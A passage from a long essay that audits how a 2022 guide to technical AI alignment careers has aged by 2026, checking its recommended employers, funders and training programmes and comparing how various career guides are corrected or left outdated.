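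A student can also work with the team without being employed by MIRI. According to MIRI's *Careers*, in a copy from March 2026, its researchers often mentor in programmes such as MATS and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, and encourage early-career people to apply. This resembles the old advice to attend a workshop and get to know the staff, except that other organisations now run the programmes.

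MIRI's finances are a reason for some caution. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million in reserve if it raised nothing more. At its planned 2026 budget of about $8 million, that reserve would last around 15 months, less than the two years MIRI prefers. It therefore ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching funds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised. MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would also fund policy and communications.

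Anyone considering a job there should also expect the work to change again. The employee who assessed the failed research push said that MIRI wants to be free to try unusual projects, most of which may fail, and does not intend to commit to a fixed programme. This approach may be a good way to look for rare successes, but it makes MIRI a poor choice for someone who would need several years of specialised study before applying.

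MIRI now best suits writers, editors and media specialists who agree that governments should stop the race to superintelligence, since their job would be to make that case. It is also a realistic option for people with technical training who want to move into policy, and they could start in the entry-level post or the mentoring programmes. A software engineer who wants to build things would do better elsewhere. Mathematicians who hoped to work on agent foundations might still find collaborators among MIRI's former staff, but they would probably need their own funding.

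## One 2022 guide checked entry by entry in 2026

MIRI is one of 24 places that Charlie Rogers-Smith recommended in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, which he posted in early June 2022: twelve employers, five funders, and seven programmes or services. The guide is worth checking closely because many people passed it on. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a post from the same month, urged effective altruists to try technical safety research for a few months and referred them to the guide for details. Its author withdrew that conclusion in May 2023, but writers on LessWrong were still linking to Rogers-Smith's guide in June 2026.

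### The 24 entries

An entry is any place Rogers-Smith sent readers to for a job, money, training or continuing help. Textbooks, lectures and blogs do not count, nor do companies he listed only as less desirable options, such as Amazon and Nvidia. If a newcomer in December 2026 could no longer apply for what he described, the entry counts as a closure, hiring freeze, pivot or lapsed programme. The best evidence is the organisation's own website, followed by recent accounts of its work.

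Ten entries have a verdict. The other fourteen are marked "unchecked" because their present state is unknown, and they may still exist.

| Entry | What it offered in 2022 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Employers** | | |
| DeepMind | Research and engineering jobs | Google DeepMind since a merger in 2023; current vacancies unchecked |
| OpenAI | Research and engineering jobs | Much larger; safety work reorganised several times |
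| Anthropic | Research and engineering jobs | Much larger |
| Google Brain | Engineering experience | Part of Google DeepMind since 2023 |
| Facebook AI Research | Engineering experience | Unchecked |
| Redwood Research | Safety research and engineering jobs | Unchecked |
| Alignment Research Center | Theoretical research jobs, some for juniors | Unchecked |
| MIRI | Theoretical research jobs | Pivot to policy and communications |
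| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Doctoral places in theory | Unchecked |
| Conjecture | Jobs at a new safety company | Unchecked |
| Cohere | Experience with language models | Unchecked |
| Hugging Face | Experience with language models | Unchecked |
| **Funders** | | |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Grants for study and independent work | Closed; successor open |
| Open Philanthropy Undergraduate Scholarship | Money for a first degree abroad | Lapsed |
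| Open Philanthropy early-career funding | Grants for study and career changes | Apparently continues under a new name |
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Support for doctoral students | Unchecked |
| Survival and Flourishing Projects | Grants | Unchecked |
| **Programmes and services** | | |
| Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) | Coding bootcamp at Redwood | Unchecked |
| ML Safety Scholars | Summer course in deep learning | Unchecked |
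| ML Alignment Theory Scholars | Research with a mentor | Running as MATS |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Eight-week reading course | BlueDot Impact runs courses of this kind |
| AI Safety Support | Conversations and a newsletter | Unchecked |
| 80,000 Hours advising | Individual career advice | Unchecked |
| Alignment Newsletter | Summaries of new research | Unchecked after July 2022 |

The counts are as follows:

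| | Employers | Funders | Programmes and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pivot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lapsed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New name, similar function | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Same name, much larger | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchecked | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **5** | **7** |

No entry appears under hiring freezes, but this is weak evidence that there were none. An institute can stop recruiting for years without any sign of it on its website, as FHI did.

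### The first-choice funder closes

Rogers-Smith told readers who wanted funding to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund by default, because it took applications at any time and answered quickly. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)* announced that policy, for grants from $1,000 to $500,000 or more.

The policy did not last. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* set a deadline, and a commenter welcomed the promise of a decision within a month and a half of that deadline. A few months later EA Funds, which ran the fund, stopped making grants for two months. *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* set an application deadline of 9 May. So both of Rogers-Smith's reasons for recommending the fund first had weakened more than a year before it closed.

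The managers announced the closure by mid-August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, when the fund still had about $3.7 million. Caleb Parikh, the fund's former lead and apparently the post's author, wrote that he and his colleagues wanted to do other things. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together. Parikh also thought the fund was less necessary than in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. Other funders had since set up large programmes, including grants for people changing careers.

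He gave another reason that is more worrying for newcomers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund, faced legal and reputational risks from some of its more unusual grants, which also took a disproportionate amount of time. His examples included grants to individuals, which Rogers-Smith had told his readers to ask for. He found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider to suit the charity. He thought this was a reasonable choice for the charity, but not one he wanted to make himself.

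EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin. The old managers chose not to pass on the name because they thought the fund had earned its reputation through the judgement of particular people, and that donors and applicants should judge the new team on its own record. As with Ought and Elicit, updating a guide required more than replacing the old name with the new one.

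EA Funds' short page *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* tells readers who follow the old advice that the fund no longer takes applications, and it links to the fund's successor. OpenAI's Superalignment page gave its readers no such notice or link.

EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at all times and supports individuals as well as organisations, usually with $10,000 to $150,000. It is a close substitute for the old fund for a researcher with a new project. It is less obviously suitable for some of the things Rogers-Smith suggested requesting, such as a tutor, a therapist, a better desk or a few months of private study. Its usual minimum is ten times the smallest grant the old fund would consider. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and study grants, and mainly lacks new organisations. The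 fund still lists training among the things it supports, so a newcomer could reasonably apply.

The new fund is also small. It began with about $1 million, mostly or entirely from the old fund's remaining money, and is trying to raise more. The Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants in its lifetime, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. At that average, the starting money would pay for roughly two dozen grants. Lundin's team warned that replies would be slower while it set up its procedures.

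Most of the old fund's remaining money, about $2.8 million, was to go to its existing applicants and other longtermist projects, largely through the first round of Lightcone Commons. In each round, evaluators rank the proposals, each donor decides which evaluators to rely on, and donors who like the same project share the cost. The first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, with another round about every three months. Individuals can apply. The managers forwarded proposals from existing Long-Term Future Fund applicants who had agreed to share them with other funders, so those applicants did not have to do anything.

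Someone who followed the 2022 guide in July 2026 could thus have applied to a fund that was about to close and, by luck, reached several donors with more to spend. But a commenter on the closure post cautioned that in such a small field, many recipients of this money will be friends or former colleagues of the people who allocate it. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. It still puts newcomers who know nobody in the field at a disadvantage.

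### Two more Open Philanthropy programmes

Open Philanthropy marked the undergraduate scholarship as permanently closed. The copy of the page under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving, gives the final deadline for places at American universities as 17 November 2023, 17 months after Rogers-Smith recommended the scholarship.

Few of his readers probably lost anything by this. According to *Open Philanthropy Undergraduate Scholarship*, which announced the 2022 round, the scholarship was for people about to start a first degree at a top university in the United States or Britain, who would not count as domestic students there. It did not fund current undergraduates to continue their degrees or software engineers to change careers. Rogers-Smith gave only the name, so readers had to open the page to find out who was eligible. The programme was generous, and Open Philanthropy put the cost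 of its June 2022 awards at about $2.2 million.

The early-career funding has fared much better. Coefficient Giving's career development programme, which appears to be its continuation, pays for most of what Rogers-Smith had in mind when he advised people to seek money for study. Coefficient Giving's examples of suitable applicants include a recent physics PhD graduate who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum and try some research.

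Robi Rahman, a chemical engineer, used his grant for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree in data science. He then spent two years at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, and now works on MIRI's technical governance team. MIRI is one of the twelve employers in the guide, and his grant came from one of the guide's five funders, but his current job did not exist when Rogers-Smith wrote it.

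Another recipient, Bryce Cai, had planned to spend his grant on introductory safety projects. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship, Coefficient Giving let him change his plans, and the internship led to a permanent job. He thinks he would have entered the field several months later without the money. Under the programme's conditions, Coefficient Giving may reject good candidates who can find equivalent funding elsewhere and may reduce a grant if the recipient starts earning.

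This programme also makes the uncertainty over the AI Fellowship less serious, because a doctoral student in machine learning can apply to it for support whether or not the fellowship still exists. There is no such fallback for Survival and Flourishing Projects, which Rogers-Smith described only as closely related to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund held several grant rounds in 2026, including three on particular themes, but these were designed to reach different types of organisation, so they are not evidence that the smaller scheme for projects has survived.

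### Programmes that were closed on the day of publication

Rogers-Smith recommended Redwood's bootcamp, ML Alignment Theory Scholars and ML Safety Scholars as training programmes for the summer of 2022. The first two had already closed applications when his guide appeared on LessWrong on 4 June, and ML Safety Scholars had stopped taking them on 31 May.

He was open about this, telling readers that the bootcamp and the theory programme would probably or possibly have future cohorts and printing the deadline for ML Safety Scholars. But these entries never gave readers of the published guide an immediate opportunity. They were predictions that the organisers would run the programmes again.

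The links would not have helped anyone test those predictions later. In a document version of *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, the bootcamp link leads to a forum post inviting applications to the program's second run. Rogers-Smith also linked to forum posts in which DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center announced that they were hiring. Links to permanent careers pages would have stayed useful for longer.

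The prediction came true for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Rogers-Smith had recommended it so that newcomers could absorb the outlook of an experienced theoretical researcher. The program, now called MATS, covers much more than theory, and its mentors have included the researchers on MIRI's policy side. A newcomer who wants to do theoretical research would need to check whether any of the current mentors work on it.

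ML Safety Scholars relied on money from the FTX Future Fund. The guide did not mention this, and Rogers-Smith had not included the fund in his list of funders. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the organisers would have needed another source of money for a second summer. Checking who funds a programme would help an author judge whether it is likely to continue.

AGI Safety Fundamentals took about five hours a week for eight weeks, and Rogers-Smith advised readers to take it after studying some deep learning. BlueDot Impact, which later reissued his guide, now runs introductory courses that serve the same purpose. Alexandra Souly, the former Microsoft engineer who retrained with a grant, took one before she decided to change careers. The content will have changed since 2022, which is an advantage in a course about recent research.

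The Alignment Newsletter could also be out of date, though less obviously. Rogers-Smith suggested spending about ten hours reading the highlights of the latest 20 to 50 issues to learn what was going on in the field. Issue 173, which linked to his guide, came out in July 2022. If few or no issues followed it, anyone who does this exercise in 2026 will learn about the field as it was before ChatGPT. The newsletter's database of summaries would still be useful for finding older papers, but it wouldn't cover current research.

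### The employers on the theoretical side

Rogers-Smith apologised for not knowing much about theoretical work. He called the places to do it "pretty weird" and listed academics, independent researchers living on grants, MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, and a few people at DeepMind and Conjecture. No established organisation had projects ready for a newcomer.

MIRI has turned to policy, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported independent work, has closed. Much of what is known to be out of date in the guide therefore affects readers who wanted to do theory. Rogers-Smith had warned them that theory was much riskier than machine learning, because they would learn fewer skills that other employers wanted and have less credibility outside the alignment community, and because the institutions supporting such work were only just being built. A reader who took this good advice seriously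 would have hesitated to stake a career on MIRI, even though the guide listed it.

He also thought that starting out by working closely with a strong theoretical researcher was probably better than doing a doctorate, and that a good doctorate was probably better than working alone. He admitted that there were very few such mentors. This ranking is more useful than his list of theoretical employers because readers can apply it to organisations that did not exist in 2022.

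For machine learning engineers, the most visible change is that Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. He had quoted the researcher Adam Gleave, who named DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and Facebook AI Research as the top four industrial laboratories. The jobs did not disappear, but applicants now have one fewer place to apply.

### Were four employers a "safe bet"?

Rogers-Smith worried that people would take a job to build their skills and then never move on to the most valuable alignment work, because it is easy to convince yourself that your current work is helping. He thought this could happen even at companies that claimed to focus on safety. But he wrote that working at Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research or OpenAI "seems like a safe bet".

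The commenter who objected thought Redwood was fine, but asked whether he meant the safety teams or the entire companies for the other three. They wanted him to say so if he meant only the teams, and otherwise to explain why anyone should trust the companies.

Rogers-Smith's warnings elsewhere in the guide make the objection strong. He wrote that it might be bad to become excellent at machine learning if that meant making AI more capable, and he called scaling up large language models "probably pretty bad". He also noted that research at Anthropic and OpenAI relied heavily on scaling. He had called engineering jobs outside the safety team at either company a safe bet, yet a reader who took one could end up doing work he thought harmful.

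Rogers-Smith did mention a possible answer, which was Anthropic's belief that it had to stay among the leading developers to do good alignment research, presumably because some dangers appear only in the most capable systems. He was unsure whether anyone could draw a clear line between safety and capabilities research.

One contributor to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* did not think Anthropic's plan was doomed, but said it relied heavily on trusting the company's leaders, whose character the contributor felt only marginally better able to judge than that of FTX's leaders. If that trust was misplaced, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race. The contributor also believed that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding all three leading companies, and would have felt better if none of them existed, though with a lot of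 uncertainty.

The comparison with FTX is a fair warning to effective altruists, many of whom had trusted Bankman-Fried. It shows that an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic's leaders are dishonest, not that they are. Newcomers therefore have good reason to look at what a company has done with its safety researchers' advice rather than at what its founders believe.

There is also a case for taking such a job even if you don't trust the company. Researchers on a safety team can study its newest models before the public sees them, and may sometimes persuade managers to delay a release. If they all resigned, the company would probably carry on without them. This argument is much stronger for safety researchers than for engineers who make training faster, so it supports the distinction the commenter asked for.

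"Safe bet" has proved accurate about employment for at least two of the four. OpenAI and Anthropic have become far larger, and an engineer who joined either in 2022 has probably had little trouble finding other work since. The term was a less reliable predictor of whether people there would be able to concentrate on safety, as the repeated reorganisations at OpenAI showed. Rogers-Smith would have helped readers more by naming particular teams or explaining what made a team worth joining.

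He was more cautious about jobs outside safety teams at places like Google Brain. He thought their value depended on the reader, especially on whether they could switch to more useful work later and stay motivated until then in a job that did not help with alignment. People who wanted to direct their own research would gain more from colleagues who thought about alignment, while future engineers would gain more from excellent engineers. These considerations would have been just as useful to someone with an offer from one of the four recommended employers.

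### Which kinds of entry lasted

Three of the 24 entries are known to have failed, counting the Long-Term Future Fund despite its successor. The share that has failed is between one in eight, if all the unchecked entries still work, and about seven in ten (17 entries), if none of them do. These figures therefore don't show whether most of the guide is out of date or most of it has survived.

The funders have fared worst so far. At least two of the five have ended, and the only one known to be open has a new name. MIRI is the only employer known to have stopped offering the work Rogers-Smith described, and four others still operate in some form. Two of the seven programmes and services continue under new names.

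Size partly explains the employers' advantage. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of employees or the backing of very large companies, so they can lose a team or a leader and keep hiring. A small grantmaker can depend on a few people who have other jobs, as the Long-Term Future Fund did.

Programmes are harder to judge because the ones that survive are the easiest to notice. MATS and BlueDot Impact appear in recent job advertisements and grant announcements, but a bootcamp that quietly stopped in 2022 would not. The five unchecked programmes and services therefore probably have a higher failure rate than the two that were checked. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the smaller employers.

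This failure rate comes from one careful author's list over four and a half years and doesn't generalise to other guides, which may have aged quite differently. Rogers-Smith wrote for technical researchers and named mostly well-known organisations, which are more likely to survive than obscure ones. He did not recommend FHI or the FTX Future Fund, so two of the largest closures in the field did not affect his list. Todd's older review recommended ten organisations, including FHI, MIRI and Ought, and all three have closed, changed their work or practically stopped recruiting. A guide to policy careers would have named different organisations.

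### The advice that named no institution

Most of the guide is about what to learn and how. Rogers-Smith thought the best preparation for an aspiring engineer, after the basics, was to reproduce the results of a few important machine learning papers. The reader writes code for a published method, trains the model and compares its performance with the paper's. This is good practice because the paper's result is already known, so if the model performs badly, the fault must be in the reader's code or settings.

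He suggested that readers start by building a small GPT-2-style language model, using someone else's code for the transformer, its basic design. A harder version was to write the transformer from scratch and then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. He advised readers to publish their code, and preferably to write about what they had learned, so that employers could see what they could do.

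The employers he quoted set similar standards. A Redwood staff member said that anyone who could write a transformer should probably already be talking to Redwood. Andy Jones of Anthropic asked whether an applicant could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Rogers-Smith stressed that this was a test of whether someone would be useful in their first week, and that people who failed it might still reach that level.

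Other advisers agree with much of this. *AGI safety career advice* also recommends reproducing papers, and argues that people can start deep learning research with first-year university mathematics if they can program. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours was still telling strong software engineers that they could apply for research jobs immediately, even without a machine learning background. 80,000 Hours had drawn on Rogers-Smith's guide, but it had several years to revise its advice.

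The tests themselves are out of date because AI coding assistants can now write a transformer on request, so a finished program no longer proves much about the person who submits it. The exercise is still a good way to learn how these models work if the reader does the thinking. An employer would now have more reason to ask what went wrong and how the applicant found out.

He thought a doctorate looked bad if artificial general intelligence was five years away, because the student would probably graduate too late to do anything useful, but that this mattered much less if it was fifteen years away. More than four years have passed since then, so a reader in 2026 should redo the calculation with a new estimate.

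He also asked readers to consider whether they could get into a good programme. For one of the top 20 in machine learning, he thought they needed roughly a first-author workshop paper and a third-author conference paper. He warned that doctorates can make people miserable, especially those who struggle without structure or close support. This advice concerns the reader as much as universities, and no change in the field has made it less relevant.

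One commenter thought his picture of technical work was too narrow. Research on truthful AI soon leads to the question of what counts as acceptable evidence, which social scientists have long studied. Researchers also need people who can recruit, train and manage the workers who judge a model's answers. A reader with either background could have finished the guide without realising that the field could use their skills. This gap existed when he published the guide and was not caused by any institution closing.

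The guide's section on forming one's own views has probably held up best. Rogers-Smith wanted readers to be able to argue from basic beliefs about the world to a conclusion such as "this line of research could reduce the risk" without relying on anyone else's authority. He quoted the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who had noticed that people often enter the field, copy what others are doing and continue for years without asking how their work is supposed to help.

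He offered several ways to practise. Readers could ask a researcher how their work would make AI safer, then explain the answer back until the researcher agreed with the summary. They could set a timer for an hour and write about a question such as whether disaster was more likely to come from failed alignment or failed coordination. To find out whether theory suited them, they could spend about 50 hours reading about one problem and another 50 trying to say something new about it. The result mattered less than whether they enjoyed the work and felt they were making progress.

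This would have protected readers from some of the failures in his list. Suppose someone understood why MIRI did agent foundations research and had decided for themselves whether it was likely to work. When MIRI gave up on it, they could have looked for others working on the same problem or moved to a different one without needing another guide, unlike people who had gone there because a guide recommended it.

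But it takes a lot of time, and Rogers-Smith did not think everyone needed to do it. DeepMind was happy to talk to engineers with only a basic knowledge of alignment, since other people would choose their projects. Readers in that position had to trust their employer's judgement instead, so they had the most to lose if a recommended employer was a poor choice.

Forming views also depends on other people. Rogers-Smith told readers that two theoretical researchers, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, might talk to anyone who had produced something promising. He also said that Michael Cohen, then at Oxford, would look at readers' answers to an assignment on his lecture, and gave Cohen's university e-mail address. Such offers can lapse without any announcement when a researcher changes jobs or becomes too busy. Readers can still do the assignment, but may have to find someone else to mark it.

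## How guides were corrected, replaced or left standing

In October 2026, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* still had no notice at the top warning readers of its age. Rogers-Smith had dated a few claims as he wrote, with notes such as "as of May 2022". For the other claims, someone who found the guide through a search engine would have to notice the post's date and guess how much had changed.

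Leaving an outdated guide alone is easiest for its author. The author can also add a notice, mark the guide as archived, publish a replacement, edit the original, or move the entries that change most often to a maintained directory.

### Leaving a guide alone

An even older page, *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016), is still online at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It lists articles, talks and papers that introduce the field's main ideas. The page is dated 29 February 2016, but it includes papers from 2017 and a link to Leike's syllabus, which 80,000 Hours published in August 2017. Someone evidently updated the page for a year or so and then stopped.

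Someone who found the page through a search engine in late 2026 would see the 2016 date but no warning. Links to the institute's latest news at the bottom make the page look more current than it is. This does little harm for most of the page, because a 2015 paper may be overtaken by newer work but can't close or stop hiring as an institution can. The weak point is Krakovna's advice to people who want to go into research, which sends them to the syllabus.

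### Notices and archive banners

The syllabus at that link now has a warning above it. 80,000 Hours added it in April 2024 to explain that Leike had written the syllabus in August 2016 and that the field had progressed substantially since then. The warning links to courses from AI Safety Fundamentals, 80,000 Hours' own reading list, and resources collected by AI Safety Support.

This is a good notice because people arriving from a search see it first and are directed elsewhere. But it was added more than seven years after the syllabus, and the old advice is still below it, including suggestions to attend MIRIx workshops and apply for Google's AI residency. The list of research groups still includes Google Brain. Another note, undated but probably older, recommends a bibliography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in place of Leike's reading list.

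Despite the notice, 80,000 Hours still listed the syllabus in September 2025 among the "selected highlights" in its archive of articles on technical safety research. Another highlight was a 2017 review of machine learning PhDs, which the organisation's newer career review describes as outdated.

Notices can go out of date too, as MIRI's did, and so can archive banners, which are stronger because they tell readers not to rely on the text at all. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compiled the alignment curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course that Rogers-Smith recommended. An old copy of the curriculum now opens with "ARCHIVED" and a statement that it is obsolete and online only for reference.

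The banner links to the latest curriculum, "which will be run in 2023", and the paragraph below it still has an invitation to apply for a course starting that February. A reader in 2026 therefore learns that the document is obsolete, but not that the replacement is three years old.

### Replacing and editing the 80,000 Hours review

80,000 Hours replaced Todd's career review in 2023, at the same web address, and has since edited the replacement in place.

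80,000 Hours also posted a lightly edited copy of the new review on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. The version on its website in August 2026 differs from that copy in several places:

| Subject | 2023 copy | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities with safety research groups | MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley | The same list without Oxford |
| Example of work on safety standards | ARC Evals | METR, the same group's later name |
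| 80,000 Hours' largest funder | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| About 300 people in the field | A current estimate | An estimate from 2022 |
| ML Alignment Theory Scholars | Suggested under theoretical research | Mentioned under empirical research |

The archive lists a 2024 update to the review, but Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving only in November 2025, so staff have changed the review at least once since that update.

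The new names save readers a few minutes of confusion, but the other changes are more useful. Oxford's removal may reflect the closure of FHI, though 80,000 Hours did not explain it on the page. Moving the scholars programme prevents a mistake that readers could now make, since 80,000 Hours says the programme's mentors focus primarily on empirical research.

Some outdated descriptions were not replaced. In August 2026, nearly three years after Elicit became a separate company, the review still described Ought as a machine learning lab building Elicit. Its entry for MIRI mentioned the institute's early concern about machine intelligence and its papers on safety, but not its turn to policy.

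The list of organisations includes the UK's AI Security Institute under the name it adopted in 2025, so the staff had not forgotten the list. More likely, they missed some faults because those were much harder to find than others. An editor who hears that Open Philanthropy has a new name can search the website for the old one, but has to think to look up Ought to learn what has happened to it.

Arguments are even harder to keep up to date. The review's advice on doctorates is based on the view that AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s. According to that advice, a reader's fit for a particular PhD matters much more than when the transformation happens. In 2025, when 80,000 Hours explained a change in its strategy, it said artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2030.

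The two dates do not contradict each other, and the advice has other support. Students can do useful research during a PhD, and can drop out if they learn they have less time than they thought. But someone who began a four-to-six-year PhD in the autumn of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032. Such a student would want to know that 80,000 Hours now takes the earlier date seriously enough to reorganise around it.

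Someone who arrives from a search sees a page of advice that looks current and can't tell which entries staff have checked recently. An edit is easier to see on Cold Takes, a blog by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Below a table of employers, a sentence about a census that 80,000 Hours was preparing begins "Added 6/25/2024". The date applies only to that sentence, but it shows readers that the author returned to the page that June.

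Replacing a guide also leaves old copies online. The 2023 forum copy still mentions Oxford and ARC Evals, and Todd's older review is on the same forum. The 2023 text is also on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading forum posts, under the title *AI safety technical research career review*. Editing the main page does not correct these copies, and a search engine may return any of them.

### BlueDot Impact's edition of the 2022 guide

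Another organisation can take over a guide that its author no longer updates. BlueDot Impact republished Rogers-Smith's guide on its AI Safety Fundamentals website, "with minor updates by Adam Jones", and released it as a podcast.

In his opening, Rogers-Smith had offered readers who did not know the arguments for alignment work three essays, by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Richard Ngo. Jones changed the opening to send them to BlueDot's AI Alignment Course. This recommendation should last longer, because BlueDot can revise the course each time it runs, while the essays will probably stay as they are. However, the course would take a reader weeks, while one of the essays could be finished in an evening.

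Readers who find this edition through a search see that somebody has updated the guide, which reassures them, perhaps more than it should. "Minor updates" is a modest description, but it doesn't show whether Jones checked the employers and funders or only tidied the text. Readers would have known how far to trust the rest if the credit line had listed the entries he checked and when he checked them.

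### 80,000 Hours turns to advanced AI

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but had also researched and written about many others. It would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and greatly raise its standard for new material on other subjects.

80,000 Hours planned to keep its existing articles and podcasts online, though those on subjects other than AI might become less prominent. Its job board would still list jobs outside AI, but with a higher bar for including them. 80,000 Hours treated articles and job listings differently because listing a job takes little time away from work on AI, while writing an article on another subject uses time the same writers could spend on AI.

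One commenter wished 80,000 Hours had kept its broad service under the existing name and launched the AI work separately. They argued that leaving old articles online was not enough, and that newer, smaller projects could not quickly replace the public's trust, strong search rankings and thirteen years of refinement.

A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and the site did not convey how urgent 80,000 Hours thought AI was. The staff member added that articles on pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming could still help people who doubted that AI would soon matter so much, and that 80,000 Hours had worked on updating its biological and nuclear material the year before.

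The decision is good news for newcomers to AI safety, because the pages they use should get more attention. But the strong search rankings that the commenter valued will keep bringing other readers to articles that staff have little time to revise, and few of those readers will know about the 2025 decision. A dated notice like the one on the syllabus would take a few minutes to add to each article.

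### Directories and job boards

A directory separates facts that change every few weeks from advice that may last for years. The launch announcement *AISafety.com* describes the website of that name as a "list-of-lists" covering courses, jobs, events, funders and organisations. The site relied heavily on volunteers, and one of its organisers paid some of the costs himself. In a later LessWrong post, lila no 2 admits that the site had thrown a lot of resources at its users, and announces a redesign to make it easier for newcomers.

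Bryce Robertson, who helps to run the site, has published a maintenance schedule. The team checks application deadlines and whether applications are open at least every two weeks. It looks for broken links at least every one to three months, depending on the page, and reviews most pages in full at least every three months. It also updates pages as soon as it hears of changes, and Robertson asks readers to report errors through a form. A page of newsletters, books and podcasts followed in March 2025, and *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* repeats the promise to keep everything current.

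If the team keeps to its schedule, a fund that closes to applicants should come off the list of open funders within about two weeks. The Future Fund's public call lasted three weeks, so a check every two weeks would have been barely fast enough for a reader who wanted to apply. But it would have kept people from preparing proposals in April 2022, after the March deadline had passed.

Job boards have a further advantage because they list vacancies rather than employers. When an employer freezes hiring, its listings expire and drop off the board, even if the people running it haven't heard about the freeze. FHI would soon have disappeared from a job board, though it could stay in Todd's review for years without recruiting. A board is less useful to a student choosing a doctorate, who needs to know who will be hiring in five years.

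A job board also reflects someone's judgement about which jobs are worth having. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Working in technical AI Safety* was once purely a careers guide. It now includes a selective board of opportunities and recommends the 80,000 Hours job board to anyone who wants a wider choice. In *Lots of links*, a large collection of resources for AI Safety Support, Linsefors warns readers about the 80,000 Hours board because it includes jobs at companies such as OpenAI that make AI more capable. She asks readers not to apply for those jobs, and not to assume that even the safety jobs there are good.

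Newcomers who read both pages will get opposite advice, and checking deadlines won't resolve the conflict. They may also rely too much on job boards. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises them to talk directly to people who have problems they want to solve, because this is more likely to lead to a job. It also warns that study and job hunting will probably take about a year.

### How an outdated entry spreads

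Guides to a small field often send readers to other guides, and an outdated entry can reach people who have never seen the page it is on. One chain of links leads from a page published in 2016 to an institute that no longer exists:

1. Krakovna's page at the Future of Life Institute sends future researchers to the AI safety syllabus.
2. The April 2024 notice on the syllabus sends them to AI Safety Support's resources. This is almost certainly *Lots of links*, AI Safety Support's general collection.
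3. *Lots of links* names FHI as an organisation in three separate lists, for technical safety, governance, and forecasting and strategy.
4. FHI's old website has only the landing page that announces its closure.

Linsefors last updated her page on 13 December 2024, eight months after FHI closed. She had checked at least some entries, because she noted that Redwood's bootcamp was not currently running. 80,000 Hours also refers to the bootcamp in the past tense, so the bootcamp entry in the 2022 guide has probably lapsed. But a "last update" date shows only when someone last changed a page. Her page still listed Ought under technical safety, and it listed Open Philanthropy's undergraduate scholarship under grants a year after the scholarship's last deadline for American universities.

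It would be unfair to blame her much, since she describes her maintenance as sporadic, asks for help with it, and advises overwhelmed newcomers to contact another organisation for guidance instead. 80,000 Hours also acted sensibly when it sent people from an old list to a newer one. But it could not know how long somebody else would keep the newer list accurate, and there is no sign that it checked again.

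Other pages also direct readers to *Lots of links*. *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* calls it great, and its only criticism is that readers can't comment to add things. Comments might also have helped with corrections, since a visitor who knew that FHI had closed could have told later visitors.

A new format can make old entries look recent. Ngo's careers document for his course begins with an extract from a guide by the researcher Adam Gleave. A bracketed note in the extract updates the link to an 80,000 Hours article that Gleave had called dated but still useful. The document then recommends several other guides, including Rogers-Smith's and an 80,000 Hours policy guide from 2017, and lists seven sources of funding.

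BlueDot released an audio version of *Careers in Alignment* (Ngo, 2025) on 4 January 2025, some years after much of its advice was written. The episode's description links to the original document, which still lists the undergraduate scholarship among the funders. Someone who found the podcast through a search would reasonably assume the advice was from 2025.

When one guide recommends another, outdated advice does less harm if the institution it leads to has posted a good closure notice. Todd recommends Rogers-Smith's guide to readers who already know a lot about AI safety, and the current 80,000 Hours review lists it as a top recommendation, partly for its advice on funding. That advice directs readers first to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose closure notice helps readers of every guide that recommended it, including guides whose authors stopped working on them long ago.

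### Whether to name institutions at all

An author could avoid many of these problems by naming no institutions and teaching readers how to judge them. Another of Karnofsky's posts on Cold Takes comes close to this. It lists kinds of work, such as safety research, information security and forecasting, with the skills each requires. He expected the list to change a lot from year to year, but one employer's closure would not make any of it wrong.

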